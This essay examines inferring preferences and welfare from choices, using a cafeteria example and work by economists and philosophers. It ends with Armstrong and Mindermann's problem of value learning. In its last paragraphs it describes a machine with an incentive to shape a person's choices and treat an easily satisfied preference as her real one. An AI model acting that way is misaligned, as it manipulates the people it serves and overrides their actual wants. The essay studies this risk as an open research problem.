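The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Ruth may take the apple because she thinks the cake is yesterday's. Given suitable beliefs, any choices are compatible with any preferences, so we can infer her preferences from her choices only if we already know or assume what she believes. An economist could answer that he only needs a single quantity that combines the two, such as how strongly she tends towards apples in this canteen. That works while her beliefs stay the same. But if the manager puts up a sign saying "baked this morning", we can predict that she will switch to cake only if we have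 kept her beliefs separate from her tastes.

So separating beliefs from preferences is a useful shortcut for a forecaster. The manager needs to separate them, because if he assumed Ruth chose apples because she prefers them, he might stop serving a cake she would love.

We can also ask whether these beliefs and preferences are real or just a way of redescribing behaviour. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that they are real in the same way as electrons and other things that scientists can't observe directly. Beck, in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, rejects three recent strategies for defending the theory that ties preferences to choices. If these philosophers are right, someone who attributes a taste for cake to Ruth may be mistaken about her even if he never makes a false prediction.

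### Finding mistakes by stating assumptions

Even if we knew that Ruth was perfectly rational, we could not tell from her choices what was good for her. Kőszegi and Rabin prove this in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*. How well off people are may depend on the options they had as well as the one they chose, and their choices within a set of options can't reveal how they feel about the set itself.

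Suppose an apple is worth 5 to Ruth when there is no cake. When there is cake, resisting it is unpleasant, so an apple is worth only 3 and the cake is worth 4. She takes the cake whenever she can, yet she would be better off if the manager stopped serving it. He could let her decide. But she might choose to keep the cake because she would hate to admit that she can't resist it, even if she would be happier if he removed it without asking.

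The same observation therefore supports a prediction about what Ruth will choose more easily than a decision on her behalf. If she picks cake today, we can predict that she will pick it in similar circumstances, though we have to decide what counts as similar. To conclude that we should pick it for her, we also have to assume that having to choose doesn't affect how much she likes each dessert.

To infer preferences, Kőszegi and Rabin recommend making modest assumptions openly and using them to identify a person's mistakes. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), they first assume just enough about someone's preferences for her bets to reveal her beliefs. They then compare those beliefs with the facts and look for a general theory of her mistakes that explains her behaviour in other situations.

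For example, Ruth watches a fair coin come up heads six times. She can bet on heads, which gives her a 55% chance of winning a dollar if heads comes up, or on tails, which gives her a 45% chance of winning it if tails comes up. She bets on tails, so her overall chance of winning is 22.5% when it could have been 27.5%. If she cares only about winning the dollar, she must think tails is more than 55% likely. After six tails she makes the opposite bet, so she apparently believes that a side that hasn't come up for a while is due.

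Now the manager lets the coin decide her dessert. After six heads, she asks for cake on tails and an apple on heads, and after six tails she asks for the reverse. Either arrangement gives her cake half the time, so if she understood coins, we could infer nothing from her request. Because we know she wrongly expects the streak to end, we can infer that she prefers cake, even though her request doesn't make cake any more likely. (The original example uses two kinds of berry.)

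All this depends on assuming that she doesn't care how the coin falls. We could instead suppose that she is perfectly rational and loves to bet on tails after a run of heads. Kőszegi and Rabin reasonably call such preferences "wacky", but they admit that a rational explanation of this kind is always available, whatever a person does. The assumption they use to exclude it seems normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but almost anyone would accept it, and the rest is ordinary inference from evidence.

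The method becomes more contentious when the mistake is about oneself. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest letting people bet on their own future choices. After lunch, Ruth might bet a small sum that she will take the apple at four o'clock, then take the cake and lose her money. Her lost bet shows that she misjudged her later hunger, but it doesn't show which dessert would be better for her at four o'clock, since she could have predicted her choice incorrectly and still chosen well.

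Kőszegi and Rabin go further in a footnote, saying it may be hard to explain what it even means to call a choice a mistake. Once Ruth has taken the cake, no data could show whether she would have been happier taking the apple from the same counter. They think welfare economics doesn't need an answer. A policy-maker decides which options people have, so he can compare how well Ruth fares with and without cake on the counter, provided he accepts some way of measuring that.

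### Judging welfare from choices alone

Other economists have tried to assume less. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, judge welfare by choices and make no claim about the preferences behind them. Roughly, their criterion counts one option as better for a person than a second if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If Ruth never takes rice pudding when there is cake, cake is better for her. This criterion never overrules a choice she makes consistently. Its main attraction, according to *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, is that it avoids unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying aims.

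However, this criterion often gives no answer. Ruth takes whichever is at the front, cake or an apple, so the criterion doesn't rank them, and this was the only comparison the manager wanted.

To get more answers, Bernheim and Rangel allow a planner to set aside suspect choices, such as those people make when they can't take in the relevant information. Suppose Ruth took apples from the front only on days when the light over the counter was broken, and on other days took cake, wherever it was. If we ignore the days when the light was broken, her choices rank cake above apples. Ignoring those days seems sensible, and we could check by experiment whether the light affects what she sees. But her choices don't show that the ones she makes in good light should count for more.

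The approach also makes an assumption at an earlier step. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) explain in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that it separates the objects of choice from circumstances that may affect a choice but that the planner considers irrelevant to welfare. It assumes that the position of the cake is one of these circumstances. If Ruth enjoyed taking the nearest thing, "cake at the front" and "cake at the back" would be different options for her, and her choices would be consistent.

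### Is there a rational agent inside?

Many behavioural economists try to reconstruct what a person would choose if she had full information, attention and self-control. Infante and colleagues think this makes sense only on a dubious picture of the mind, in which each of us contains a rational agent with consistent preferences inside a psychological shell that distorts what it does.

Infante and colleagues test the picture using the cafeteria with the movable cake, a standard example in this literature. They imagine an ordinary man called Joe, who behaves in the cafeteria as Ruth does, and a "SuperReasoner" who is like Joe but has unlimited intelligence, memory, information and willpower. They ask whether the position of the cake would make any difference to SuperReasoner.

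If we gave Ruth these powers, she would know exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring her and what the apple would do for her health, but she might still find that neither was better overall. She would still feel drawn to whichever was at the front, and it is hard to say what principle of reasoning she would break by taking it. If we insisted that a rational person must rank every pair of options, she would have to make up a ranking, but this wouldn't be a preference that the ordinary Ruth had all along.

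Some errors are much less controversial. Infante and colleagues mention households that buy energy from one supplier when another sells exactly the same thing for less. We can call this a mistake because nearly everyone would rather pay less, whatever else they want. There is no similarly shared preference between cake and apples. In one experiment they describe, people who had just received a mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while people choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The results suggest that people are inconsistent, but they don't establish whether the first price was too high or the second too low.

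This criticism is more fundamental than Theorem 1, which leaves us with too many reward functions to choose from. If Infante and colleagues are correct, there may be no right reward function for her choice between cake and apples. We could always write one that depends on which food is at the front, but it would only describe what she does.

We could let people identify their own mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, paid subjects to report which general principles of choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The subjects then chose between lotteries, and could reconsider any choice that broke a principle they had endorsed. Many of them wanted to follow the standard principles and revised their choices to fit. This is evidence about how people regard their own decisions, and it doesn't depend on postulating a hidden rational self. However, the method only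 works when people have a principle and can see that they have broken it. If Ruth endorses "the position of the food shouldn't matter", she has to change what she does on some days, but she could do that without eating more apples. We would also be assuming that her considered view has more authority than what she does at the counter. Most of us believe this, but we can't learn it from watching her.

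### Predicting Ruth and pleasing her

Armstrong told Kokotajlo that treating someone as a planner with a reward is basically a form of the intentional stance, and that the division between planner and reward is not a natural fact about the world. He said we choose to describe people this way either to predict them more easily, which was Dennett's purpose, or to find out what they prefer and give it to them, which was Armstrong's.

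| Purpose | What we have to assume | Could evidence test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict Ruth's dessert at the usual counter | She will go on as before | Yes, by watching her |
| Predict the effect of a sign about fresh cake | What she believes now, and how she acts on her beliefs | Yes, by putting up the sign |
| Decide which desserts to offer her | Which choices show what she wants, and how having a choice affects her | Partly, if we accept some measure of how she is doing |
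| Judge that she was wrong to take the cake | A standard for choosing well | No, although she may tell us her own |

Someone who only wants to predict behaviour can use charity only when it improves his predictions. He can keep "she wants cake" if it gives good predictions and switch to "she takes what's at the front" if that gives better ones, without having been wrong about anything that mattered to him. Even the degenerate pairs don't make his predictions worse.

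The manager has to be more careful, because accounts that predict equally well may imply that he should serve different things. He needs the principle of charity to distinguish what Ruth wants from what she wants to avoid, and if Davidson and Lewis are correct, charity is part of what it means for her to want something. He also has to decide which of her choices were mistakes. Facts about her eyesight, beliefs and hunger are relevant, but even all such facts might not settle it.

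He could try to avoid the decision by defining Ruth's preference as something he can measure, such as what she would say the next morning she was glad to have eaten. He could then learn her preferences empirically, by asking her on enough mornings and predicting her answers on the rest. But choosing the next morning, rather than the moment when she is enjoying the cake, is a value judgement, and he can't learn from her answers whether he chose well.

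Inferring goals is harder still when the observer also influences the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this general problem in an appendix, with manipulative advertising as a mild case. A system shows people adverts, sees them buy the products and concludes that they really like the products. Similarly, if a machine puts cake at the front of a dessert counter and Ruth takes it, she may be rational and want whatever is at the front. Or she may want an apple every day, and the display may override her preference. Both accounts predict the same choices. On the first, any arrangement gives her what she wants, while on the second the machine should put the apples at the front.

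Armstrong and Mindermann say that an action overrides someone's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves that function badly. A machine can't use this definition to check its own conduct until it has settled what Ruth's reward function is. It also has an incentive to act as if she wants whatever is at the front, even if it thinks this very unlikely, because that preference is extremely easy to satisfy. If the machine maximises her expected reward, it may arrange the counter to suit that preference, provided that she would lose little by this if she really wants apples.
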